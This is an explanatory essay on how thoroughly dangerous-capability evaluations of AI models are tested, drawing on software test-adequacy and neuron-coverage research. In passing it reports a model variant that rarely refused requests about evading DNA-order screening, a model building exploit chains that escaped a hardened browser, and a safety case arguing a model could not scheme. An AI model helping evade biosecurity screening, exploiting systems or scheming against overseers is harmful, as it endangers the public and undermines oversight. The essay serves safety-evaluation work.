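# What adequate coverage would mean for dangerous capability evaluations

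## Dangerous capability evaluations and the claim that enough was tested

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks get most of the attention. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for building these tests, defines a dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path of misuse. The definition excludes actual harm, which also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters act on the model's output.

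Developers run most of these tests themselves, shortly before they release a model, and publish the results in a system card. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the two models. Outside organisations usually test at the developer's invitation and on a tight schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. The most consequential finding in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) was that an early variant of the model, run without the usual classifiers (separate programs that screen for dangerous content), rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant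 that refused every request in the test.

Developers use the results to help decide whether to release a model as it is, add safeguards first, or restrict who can use it. They can move between these options quickly. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use its Mythos-class model, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

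### The main forms of evaluation

Question sets are the simplest kind of evaluation. A harmless example is OpenAI's Bio-Probe, described in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Other sets test knowledge closer to dangerous capabilities. The Virology Capabilities Test asks multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Experts averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58.

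Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it work through many steps. Turner quotes an example from OpenAI's system card, in which Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three benign organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design a two-stage check of its own findings. Because the organisms are benign, this is a proxy task, meaning a safe and gradable task that stands in for a dangerous one.

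In red teaming, people probe the model for the worst it can contribute and can change course as they learn. Anthropic ran a harmless version with Frontier Design Group. Five teams, each with PhD-level biology expertise and a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how a crop could resist a hypothetical engineered strain of the fungus *Magnaporthe oryzae*. Two of the teams had plant pathologists and three had general microbiologists. The pathologist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the pathologist teams on every measure. The concern is that a model could replace scarce expertise, and a crop-protection problem lets testers study that without anyone designing a weapon.

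Human uplift trials measure uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than with other available tools. A harmless trial might give two groups of beginners the same bench task, such as growing a safe strain of bacteria and extracting a piece of its DNA. One group would use the model, the other would use only a search engine, and the experimenters would compare how many people in each group finished. Without the second group, the trial could collect opinions about uplift but couldn't measure it. In the crop exercise, seven of nine participants judged the task impossible without the model. Their judgment is useful, but every team had the model, so nobody observed what the participants could have done without it.

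All four forms depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, agent software, computing budget or further training. For several of its biology tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot with the harmlessness safeguards removed, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Results also depend on who is asking. Two of the chemistry experts who red-teamed the model rated its help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert. A third gave it zero on the same scale, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

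### What a success settles and a clean result leaves open

If the third chemist had been the only one, Anthropic would have had a clean result, meaning an evaluation in which the model did not show the dangerous capability. That result would have been misleading if the other two were right. A zero from one expert does not cancel what the other two obtained. A tester needs only one genuine instance to establish that a model can do something, but to establish that it cannot, the tester has to make a claim about every prompt, tool and user that nobody tried.

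Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers how far a result should move a reader's belief between two hypotheses, that the model can produce the harmful output under some elicitation procedure or that it cannot under any. If a procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 5 per cent. If even a capable model rarely produces the output, a test that finds no harmful output leaves the odds roughly unchanged however many prompts the testers use, because a capable model would probably have passed too.

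On this account, a clean result is evidence that a model lacks an ability to the extent that the tests would probably have drawn the ability out if the model had it. Kaur calculates elsewhere in the paper how strong the evidence from a given number of trials can be. But the clean result doesn't show how likely the tests were to find the ability. That depends on a further claim, that the tests covered enough of the ways the ability could have appeared.

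OpenAI went through both stages in a month with the model it released as GPT-6 Astra. Its policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a capability level called High and a higher one called Critical. A model can count as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule this out, although it had no proof at that point that the model had the ability. It paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and promised to involve government agencies in further testing.

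By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from expert-led tests that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model built a chain of exploits that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host machine. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards, and it initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers.

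Even this positive finding needed some extrapolation, because it covered two kinds of target, a browser and an operating system, and the threshold refers to many. A success proves that a model can do a particular task, but judging whether the model meets a threshold that covers a wide range of tasks still takes judgement. Some apparent successes may also be false. Anthropic plans to retire a test in which models design DNA fragments meant to slip past screening, partly because the test's automatic grader may pass designs that would never yield a working virus. The grader may also reject approaches that would work. A success is stronger evidence than a clean result only if it has been verified, and verification is harder in biology than in cybersecurity, where testers can run an exploit and see whether it works.

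### Safety cases and inability arguments

Developers usually set out the further claim in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It consists of the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example in which the developer divides that claim into a set of capability "red lines" and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them. This argument holds only if the list of red lines is complete and the tests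 for each would have detected a model that crossed it.

Outside reviewers have challenged an actual inability argument on this ground. Google DeepMind had argued that a model could not scheme (covertly pursue aims of its own), partly because it lacked situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances as an AI system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a counter-case in which the reviewers count about three of the suite's eleven tests of that awareness as distinct. The safety case also never explicitly defined the "basic" awareness the model was supposed to lack, and the reviewers concluded that nobody could independently check whether the suite covered it. Their objection does not depend on the model's scores.

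### Four things a set of tests can cover

Coverage is the share of a stated set of things that the tests have exercised, so a claim of coverage means little until someone states the set. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have four sets to consider.

Threat actors are the types of people or groups that might misuse a model, described by their skill, resources and aims. A model that gives a virologist no additional help may still help a chemistry graduate a great deal. Uplift pathways are the ways a model's help can lead to harm. They are usually chains of steps, such as choosing an agent, obtaining it, producing it and releasing it, and testing one step gives little information about the others. Task types are the kinds of work that testers give the model, from answering a question to troubleshooting an experiment or running a long project alone. Elicitation methods are the ways testers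 draw out a model's performance. Tests that use only plain prompts do not show what the same model could do with better tools or further training.

A clean result can be unreliable if testing misses any one of these or a combination of them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safety measures fail, lists several causes of failed evaluations, including tests that omit relevant abilities, conditions that are too narrow, and separate tests of components that behave dangerously only when they work together.

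### Inability arguments in late 2026

For a few years, developers relied mainly on the inability argument, often without writing it down. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an article from about the start of 2025, reported that Lawrence Chan of the evaluation non-profit METR thought developers were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year".

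For the strongest models in biology and cybersecurity, developers have since largely given up the argument. Anthropic's current top models, announced on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), are a single underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections in cybersecurity and biology; organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic explains on its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, that the model's abilities are "advanced enough that they could be misused" for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons. When a safeguard flags a query, Fable usually passes it to a weaker Claude model. Similarly, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November with ratings of Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra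 in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

A developer needs less evidence to assume that a model has an ability than to prove it. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. The company finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses this threshold, so it "conservatively" assumes that its recent top models do. Once it has made that assumption and put the safeguards in place, it matters little whether the CB-1 tests were complete, and the question of what testing missed applies mainly to the safeguards.

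Coverage still matters wherever a developer claims that a model falls below some level. For example, OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Sol to be below High for AI self-improvement, while it rated Astra at High. Fable's rerouting of queries to a weaker model also depends partly on such a claim, because it makes sense only if the help that model gives, with its own safeguards in place, is acceptable.

The most consequential claims of this sort now concern the higher thresholds. A model reaches Anthropic's CB-2 threshold if it can replace the rare specialists whose scarcity is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could not, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still restricted access to dual-use research biology rather than rely on that judgement alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System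 Card* (2026) likewise separates evaluations for High biological capability from those for Critical, and a rating of High implies that the company does not place the models at Critical.

Such tests may not reliably detect when a model crosses the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2. The evidence he quotes includes team exercises on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, in which no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he asks what higher score would have triggered the threshold, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He is objecting to the lack of an adequacy criterion, a rule for deciding when a set of tests is sufficient for its purpose. Without one, readers who accept the verdict on this model still have no way to judge the verdict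 on the next model.

A developer that has conceded that its model has a dangerous ability must still choose which parts of that ability to restrict. Each use it allows implies a smaller claim of absence, namely that the help gives an attacker little, or at least less than it gives everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.1 helps any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. A pathway to harm that nobody thought to test may run through the work a developer allows. In September, OpenAI published guidelines for the documentation it thinks should be required before frontier training runs continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*,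 OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star".

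## What makes a set of tests adequate in software engineering

Software engineers have spent about fifty years looking for the kind of rule that Mowshowitz found missing from Anthropic's tests. They need one because they cannot test everything. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need more than 580 years to try them all. For most programs the order of the inputs also matters, which is partly why NIST, the US standards institute, calls exhaustive testing impractical. Testers therefore have to stop before they have tried everything, and they need a reason for stopping where they do.

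Testers often stop testing because they have run out of money or time. This was still common practice when Zhu, Hall and May surveyed the field in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997). An adequacy criterion gives testers a better reason to stop, and it can take two forms. A stopping rule takes a program, its specification and a set of tests, and returns yes or no. A measurement takes the same inputs and returns a degree of adequacy between 0 and 1. A tester can turn a measurement into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold, such as running 80 per cent of the program's statements. The choice of 80 per cent is a separate decision that the measurement does not justify.

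In both forms, testers judge adequacy by what the tests exercised, not by whether the program passed, which they check separately. Good results therefore cannot make up for tests that exercise too little of the program.

### Reliable and valid tests

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that testing can show the presence of bugs "but never their absence". Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved in *Toward a theory of test data selection* that testing can show the absence of bugs if the criterion for choosing tests is both reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it lead to the same verdict on the program. It is valid if, for every error in the program, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion would reveal that error.

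Suppose a programmer has to write a function that doubles a number, but writes one that squares it. The input 2 gives 4, which is correct, and the input 3 gives 9, which is wrong. Either input runs the function's only statement, so either satisfies the criterion "run every statement". That criterion is valid here because the input 3 reveals the error, but it is unreliable because a tester could choose 2 and miss it. The criterion "use only 0 and 2" is reliable because the function always passes, but it is not valid because neither input can reveal the error.

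When a criterion is both valid and reliable, a program that passes one test set satisfying it must be correct. If the program contained an error, some test set satisfying the criterion would make it fail, because the criterion is valid. Since the criterion is also reliable, the program would then fail on every such set, including the one it passed, which is a contradiction.

Testers can rarely establish both properties. Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example that running every statement, or even every path through the program, is not usually enough to make tests reliable. According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties, although for any particular program a criterion always has at least one. If test sets that meet the criterion give different results, at least one of them has failed and so revealed an error. But a tester who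 does not know what errors the program contains cannot tell which property is missing. Researchers then moved from ideal criteria to workable approximations.

Goodenough and Gerhart's idea of reliability also applies to AI evaluations. A rule such as "have one chemistry expert probe the model" is unreliable because two testers could both follow it and reach opposite conclusions, as the chemists who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 did.

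### Properties that a criterion should have

*Axiomatizing software test data adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) lists properties, called axioms, that any reasonable adequacy criterion should have. For every program, some finite set of tests must satisfy the criterion. An empty set must never satisfy it. The criterion must not always require exhaustive testing. The most important axiom is monotonicity, which means that adding tests to an adequate set never makes it inadequate.

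Weyuker checked five existing criteria and found that only two satisfied all of her axioms. One that failed was the original form of mutation adequacy, which required tests to detect small artificial faults planted in a program. It also required the program to give the correct output on every test, so adding a test that revealed a real bug could make an adequate set inadequate. Weyuker proposed dropping the correct-output requirement.

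Ammann and Offutt's textbook, *Introduction to Software Testing*, defines a coverage criterion as a rule or collection of rules that imposes test requirements on a set of tests, and requires the rules to describe those requirements completely and unambiguously. Starting from this definition, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that a coverage criterion must be monotonic, must give the same result regardless of the order in which the tests run, and must have a known maximum so that testers can tell when they have finished.

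Statement coverage has all three properties. If a program has ten statements and the tests have run six of them, coverage is 60 per cent. Adding another test can raise the figure but cannot lower it. Running the same tests in reverse order still gives 60 per cent. The maximum is 100 per cent, when the tests have run all ten statements.

Kim and colleagues criticise a measure that lacks these properties, though it can look reasonable at first. It scores tests of a neural network by how widely a neuron's output varies. Two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more that produce +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the larger set exercises everything that the smaller one did. The measure's designers proposed counting a test only when it raises the score, but this makes the order matter. A tester who starts with +5 and −5 scores 25, then 62.5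 after adding the other pair, while one who starts with +10 and −10 scores 100 and discards the other pair. Variance also has no upper limit, so there is no score at which testing is complete.

Even a criterion with a maximum may be impossible to satisfy in full, because many programs contain code that no input can reach. Weyuker later studied a demanding criterion that follows each value from where a program sets it to where the program uses it. Zhu and colleagues report that an average of 49 per cent of the paths it required in one group of programs, and 56 per cent in another, were impossible to execute. Testers can leave such items out of the total, but somebody has to decide which ones are impossible, and every item wrongly excluded inflates the coverage figure.

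Under Weyuker's axioms, adequate tests of every component do not guarantee that the whole program has been adequately tested. For example, two modules of a drug infusion pump might each work correctly while one sends a flow rate in millilitres per hour and the other reads it as millilitres per minute. Adequate tests of the whole program do not guarantee that each component has been adequately tested either. A tester also cannot assume that two programs need the same tests because their code is similar or because they do the same job. AI evaluators face these problems when they test one step of a pathway to harm at a time, or when they test an earlier snapshot of a model, as Anthropic did for several of its biology tests.

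A criterion can satisfy the axioms and still be poor. Zweben and Gourlay (1989), commenting on Weyuker's paper, were among the critics who questioned whether axioms could usefully compare criteria, since most existing criteria satisfied the same ones. It is easy to invent a poor criterion that meets the basic requirements, such as one point for each different test, up to a maximum of 100. More tests never lower the score, their order doesn't matter and the maximum is known, but a tester could reach it with a hundred nearly identical inputs. Weyuker later excluded this kind of count by adding an axiom that requires every adequate set to run every reachable statement. A developer that reports only how many prompts its red-teamers tried is giving the same kind of count.

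### Statement, branch and condition coverage

The most widely used criteria are based on counting parts of a program's code. The infusion pump's alarm, for example, might have to sound when the pump is running (A) and either the line is blocked (B) or the bag is empty (C). The programmer would write the decision "A and (B or C)", followed by a statement that sounds the alarm.

Statement coverage is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run. A single test, with the pump running and the line blocked, sets off the alarm and achieves 100 per cent statement coverage of this piece of code. It would still achieve 100 per cent if a mistake in the decision made the alarm sound all the time.

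Branch coverage, also called decision coverage, is the share of possible decision outcomes that the tests exercise. Full branch coverage requires at least one more test, in which the alarm stays silent, such as one with the pump off and the line still blocked. Both tests would still pass if the programmer had forgotten about the line and the bag and written just "A".

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which aviation rules require for the most critical aircraft software, would catch that mistake. It includes the requirements of branch coverage and adds one for each condition inside a decision. The tests must include two cases which show that this condition can change the outcome by itself. Verifysoft's *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)*, a manual for a testing tool, calls the two cases an independence pair. For the pump alarm, four tests provide all the pairs:

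| Test | Pump running (A) | Line blocked (B) | Bag empty (C) | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | true | true | false | sounds |
| FTF | false | true | false | silent |
| TFF | true | false | false | silent |
| TFT | true | false | true | sounds |

TTF and FTF differ only in A, and the alarm changes between them. It also changes between TTF and TFF, which differ only in B, and between TFF and TFT, which differ only in C. If a programmer had written just "A", the code would now fail on TFF, where the pump is running normally and the alarm should be silent.

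Three conditions have eight possible combinations, so MC/DC halves the number of tests here. A decision with n conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, but n + 1 tests can be enough for MC/DC. For ten conditions, that is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

Running fewer tests can miss errors that appear only in the untested combinations. Suppose the programmer wrote "B or C, but not both" where the requirement was "B or C". All four tests would still give the right result. The alarm would fail to sound only in TTT, when the line is blocked and the bag is empty at the same time. To catch such errors, testers can use combinatorial coverage, which requires testing particular combinations of values.

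Path coverage requires the tests to follow every path through the program from start to finish. Testers often cannot achieve this because a program with a loop can have an unlimited number of paths. Path coverage would not have caught the error in the squaring function either, since that function has only one path and a test with the input 2 covers it.

### Code, specifications and inputs

Testers can draw up their list of things to cover from many sources, and each source leaves out different things. *Software Testing & Debugging*, a university course, mentions source code, user manuals, design diagrams and the input space, among others.

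A tester who works only from the code cannot notice what is missing from it. If the pump should also have a low-battery alarm and the programmer forgot to write one, the code contains no statement or branch for it. The tests can then reach 100 per cent on every measure of code coverage even though the pump lacks a safety function.

A tester who checks each requirement in the specification would find the missing alarm, but would have no reason to look for functions that nobody specified. For example, a programmer might have left in a service code that mutes every alarm. Tests could cover every requirement without anyone entering the service code, but a tool that measured code coverage would show that some lines had never run.

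Criteria based on the input space need only a description of what the program accepts. For the pump's flow-rate setting, a tester might divide the range into zero, low, normal and high, and try one value from each group. This works if the program treats all values in a group alike, but the tester would probably miss an error that occurs only at 47 millilitres per hour. Testers can also sample inputs according to how often people use them. This tends to find the failures that users would meet most often, but it can leave rare situations almost untested.

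Zhu and colleagues report wide agreement that testers should use both the program and its specification. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities can't fully follow that advice, because a language model acquires its abilities in training and its neurons do not correspond to separate functions as lines of code can. Evaluators work from lists of threat actors, uplift pathways, task types and elicitation methods, which are closer to a specification or a division of the input space. A dangerous ability that nobody anticipated is an extra function, like the pump's service code, and appears on none of these lists. Software testers can look for such functions in the lines that their tests never ran, but evaluators can't do the same with a model.

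### Coverage and fault finding

Researchers study empirically whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. They cannot count the undiscovered faults in a real program, so they usually plant their own. A tool makes thousands of copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition or a deleted call. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one of its tests fails on it.

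Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, ran the largest study of this kind at the time. They took five Java programs of between 80,000 and 724,000 lines and drew random suites from the developers' own tests. For each program they made 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for a total of 31,000 across the five programs. For each suite, they measured statement coverage, decision coverage and a criterion related to MC/DC that requires every combination of conditions, then calculated the share of mutants the suite detected.

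Suites with higher coverage tended to detect more mutants, but this partly reflects size, because a larger suite usually runs more code and also detects more mutants. Kendall's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. Between the ranking of suites by coverage and the ranking by mutants detected, it was 0.79 to 0.95 for all five programs.

When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. For Joda Time, a date and time library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter types of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage did.

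The study also measured how thoroughly a suite tests the code it runs, separately from how much code it runs. The measure was the share of mutants in that code that the suite detected. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation between coverage and this share was −0.35, even with suites of all sizes pooled. Its higher-coverage suites included tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the faults in it.

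Some researchers viewed coverage more favourably. At the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues (2014), in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers*, pointed out that a developer usually has one suite to judge and seldom compares several for the same program. Across many open-source projects, they found that statement coverage best predicted how many mutants a suite would detect, and that adding the suite's size did not improve the prediction. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that this was hard to interpret, because a model that includes coverage has already captured much of the effect of size. In *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage for Measuring Test Suite Effectiveness?* (2015), a mutation-testing researcher objected to how online discussions had presented the Inozemtseva and Holmes study. He took its main result to be the strong relation between raw coverage and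 mutants detected.

Holmes and Gopinath later co-wrote *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that researchers should not control for size by drawing random suites of a fixed size. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, expose a bug or raise coverage, so the size of a suite is a result of their work rather than a goal. In the extreme case where every test covered exactly one new statement, all suites of a hundred tests would have the same coverage. Coverage could not correlate with fault detection among those suites, even if larger suites found more faults only because they ran more statements.

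Chen and colleagues made a different comparison, using 231 real faults from Java programs. They built suites by picking tests at random and keeping only those that increased coverage, then compared them with purely random suites of the same size. The coverage-guided suites were more likely to detect the fault. Until they reached full coverage, they also did at least as well as suites chosen to detect mutants. After that point, coverage could no longer help in choosing tests, but undetected mutants still could. The researchers also cut down suites that detected the fault, keeping only enough tests to preserve full coverage, and many of the smaller suites no longer detected it. When they instead kept enough tests to preserve the detection of mutants, most of the smaller suites still detected the fault.

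So coverage helps a tester choose the next test, but a suite with full coverage can still miss real faults. These findings are compatible with the 2014 study, in which nobody had selected the tests to raise coverage. The dispute has also influenced work on AI. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) cite the Inozemtseva and Holmes result alongside their own doubts about neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*

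The evidence on both sides cannot show how much a full test suite misses, which is what a reader of a clean result most needs to know. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was harmless, which removed 35 per cent of the mutants for one program. Chen and colleagues used faults that developers had already found, with the tests that accompanied them. Both studies therefore measured how well part of a test suite finds what the whole suite can find.

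Low coverage shows testers where to look next, because tests cannot reveal a fault in code they never run. Even with high coverage, tests can miss faults, because a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore recommend using coverage to find under-tested parts of a program and advise against setting a fixed percentage as a target for quality.

A coverage percentage also counts every item equally, although some failures matter far more than others. Zhu and colleagues describe a result for programs whose inputs fall into groups. If no test has failed so far, the best number of tests for each group is proportional to how often people use it multiplied by the harm a failure there would do. Suppose 99 per cent of commands to the pump are routine adjustments and 1 per cent are emergency stops, and a failed emergency stop does a thousand times as much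 harm as a failed adjustment. The tester should then run about ten times as many tests on emergency stops as on routine adjustments, even though one test of each would give 100 per cent coverage of the two groups.

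## Neuron coverage and the case against it

Code coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly tests have exercised a neural network. Such a network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the previous layer and passes a single number, its output, to the next layer. Training determines how much weight each neuron gives to each number it receives. Programmers write only the code that does this arithmetic, and almost any input runs all of it. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input achieved 100 per cent code coverage in most of the systems tested, and proposed measuring coverage by counting neurons instead.

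Most of the later evidence suggests that neuron coverage doesn't work, at least with the measures researchers have tried so far. If it did, evaluators of dangerous capabilities could look inside a model for parts their tests never reached.

### The formula and the original evidence

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test. For a set of tests T and a threshold t:

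NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one test x in T) ÷ (total number of neurons)

Here out(n, x) is the output of neuron n on test x, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within its layer. Harel-Canada and colleagues give an example with five hidden neurons and one output neuron. A single input pushes four of the six above 0 but only one above 0.75, so coverage is 4/6 (67 per cent) at a threshold of 0 and 1/6 (17 per cent) at a threshold of 0.75. If a second input pushes two more neurons above 0.75, one of which was at 0 on the first input, coverage rises to 5/6 at the lower threshold and 3/6 at the higher one.

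In Pei and colleagues' tests, the random inputs that ran all of the code typically activated less than 10 per cent of the neurons. To raise that figure, they built a tool, also called DeepXplore, that works on several networks trained for the same task. The tool starts with an ordinary input and changes it step by step to activate more neurons and make the networks disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new input by hand. In one case, a self-driving network correctly turned left on one image but turned right, into a guard rail, on a slightly darker version.

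The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons, taking about a second on a laptop, on average, to find each one. Its inputs achieved 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs, and 33.2 per cent higher than adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network answer wrongly. Retraining the networks on the tool's inputs improved their accuracy by up to 3 per cent.

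These results show that the tool finds errors, but not that coverage helped it do so. The search optimized for disagreement and coverage together, and inputs designed to activate more neurons will score higher on a count of activated neurons. Pei and colleagues wrote that high neuron coverage alone might not produce many errors.

### The main variants

A single threshold treats each neuron as either on or off. Other researchers soon proposed finer measures. Several of these use the range of each neuron's output on the training data. If a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training and the tester divides that range into ten sections, tests that produce outputs of 2.5 and 7.1 cover two of the ten. An output of 12 falls outside the range and counts towards boundary coverage.

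| Measure | What testers count | What a test must do to cover an item |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Neurons | Push the neuron's output above a threshold |
| k-multisection coverage | k equal sections of each neuron's training range | Produce an output in that section |
| Boundary coverage | Two regions per neuron, below and above its training range | Produce an output in that region |
| Top-k coverage | Neurons | Make the neuron one of the k most active in its layer |
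| Surprise coverage | Sections of a scale that runs from familiar to surprising | Produce a surprise score in that section |
| MC/DC-like coverage | Pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers | Show that a change in the first neuron can by itself change the second |

Surprise coverage scores how unusual a test input is by comparing the pattern of neuron outputs it produces with the patterns produced by the training data, whereas the other measures count parts of the network. Testers can set an upper limit on the score to exclude irrelevant inputs, such as a picture of an apple when testing a traffic-sign reader.

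The last measure in the table adapts the independence pairs of the pump alarm. One version measures whether a change in one neuron's sign can independently change the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, left it out of their main comparison of coverage measures because it takes too long to calculate.

### High scores from few tests

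With a low threshold, a small number of inputs can cover nearly the whole network. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage for suites of 100 ordinary images. For DenseNet121, an image classifier with 563,210 neurons, coverage was 96 per cent at a threshold of 0 and 0.16 per cent at a threshold of 0.75. A tester could therefore report almost full coverage or almost none for the same images by changing the threshold, and there was no accepted way to choose it.

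Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, found that the training data for a small network that classifies handwritten digits already covered every neuron at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. When they added adversarial examples ten at a time, most coverage measures rose quickly and then levelled off. Once a measure levels off, it cannot help a tester choose the next test, although the network may still have many faults.

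One variant, which counts the different patterns formed by the most active neurons in each layer, had the opposite problem. Its count grew almost in proportion to the number of images, whether or not they were adversarial, so Yan and colleagues concluded that using it was nearly the same as counting the tests.

### Whether coverage or the search found the faults

In early studies, coverage rose when researchers added adversarial examples to a test set, and they took this as a sign that coverage tracked how well a test set could find faults. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the examples also made the test set larger. They started with 5,000 ordinary images, which gave k-multisection coverage of 58.53 per cent for one network. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50 per cent.

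Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the faults reported by coverage-based tools were probably found by searching for inputs that fool the network, rather than by achieving high coverage. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples were spread throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, while natural inputs were very sparse. A search designed to fool the network could therefore succeed almost anywhere in that space.

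An experiment by Yan and colleagues supports this explanation. They generated adversarial examples by following a network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error, while changing coverage as little as possible. The examples still fooled the networks almost 100 per cent of the time, so a tester can find plenty of faults of this kind without covering anything new.

Compared with DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage to guide its search, the unrestricted gradient method fooled seven of the eight networks more often, usually with much smaller changes to the images. On one network that reads house numbers, it succeeded every time, compared with 61.7 per cent for DeepHunter.

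Chen and colleagues then ran a larger study on nine combinations of dataset and network, covering images, driving and speech. For each combination and each way of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets, all the same size, with random proportions of ordinary and adversarial inputs. They checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more adversarial inputs.

With sets of 1,000 inputs, k-multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in only 1 of 29 cases and a negative correlation in 13. The best of the five structural measures, which counted only outputs above a neuron's training range, had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in 5.

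One form of surprise coverage did better, with moderate to very strong positive correlations for five of the nine combinations. But it showed little or no relationship on ImageNet, the largest and most varied image collection in the study. Its results also depended heavily on the upper limit for irrelevant inputs. For the ResNet-20 network, lowering the limit changed the correlation from 0.71 to −0.86. Chen and colleagues found no guidance on how to set the limit.

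### Raising coverage on purpose

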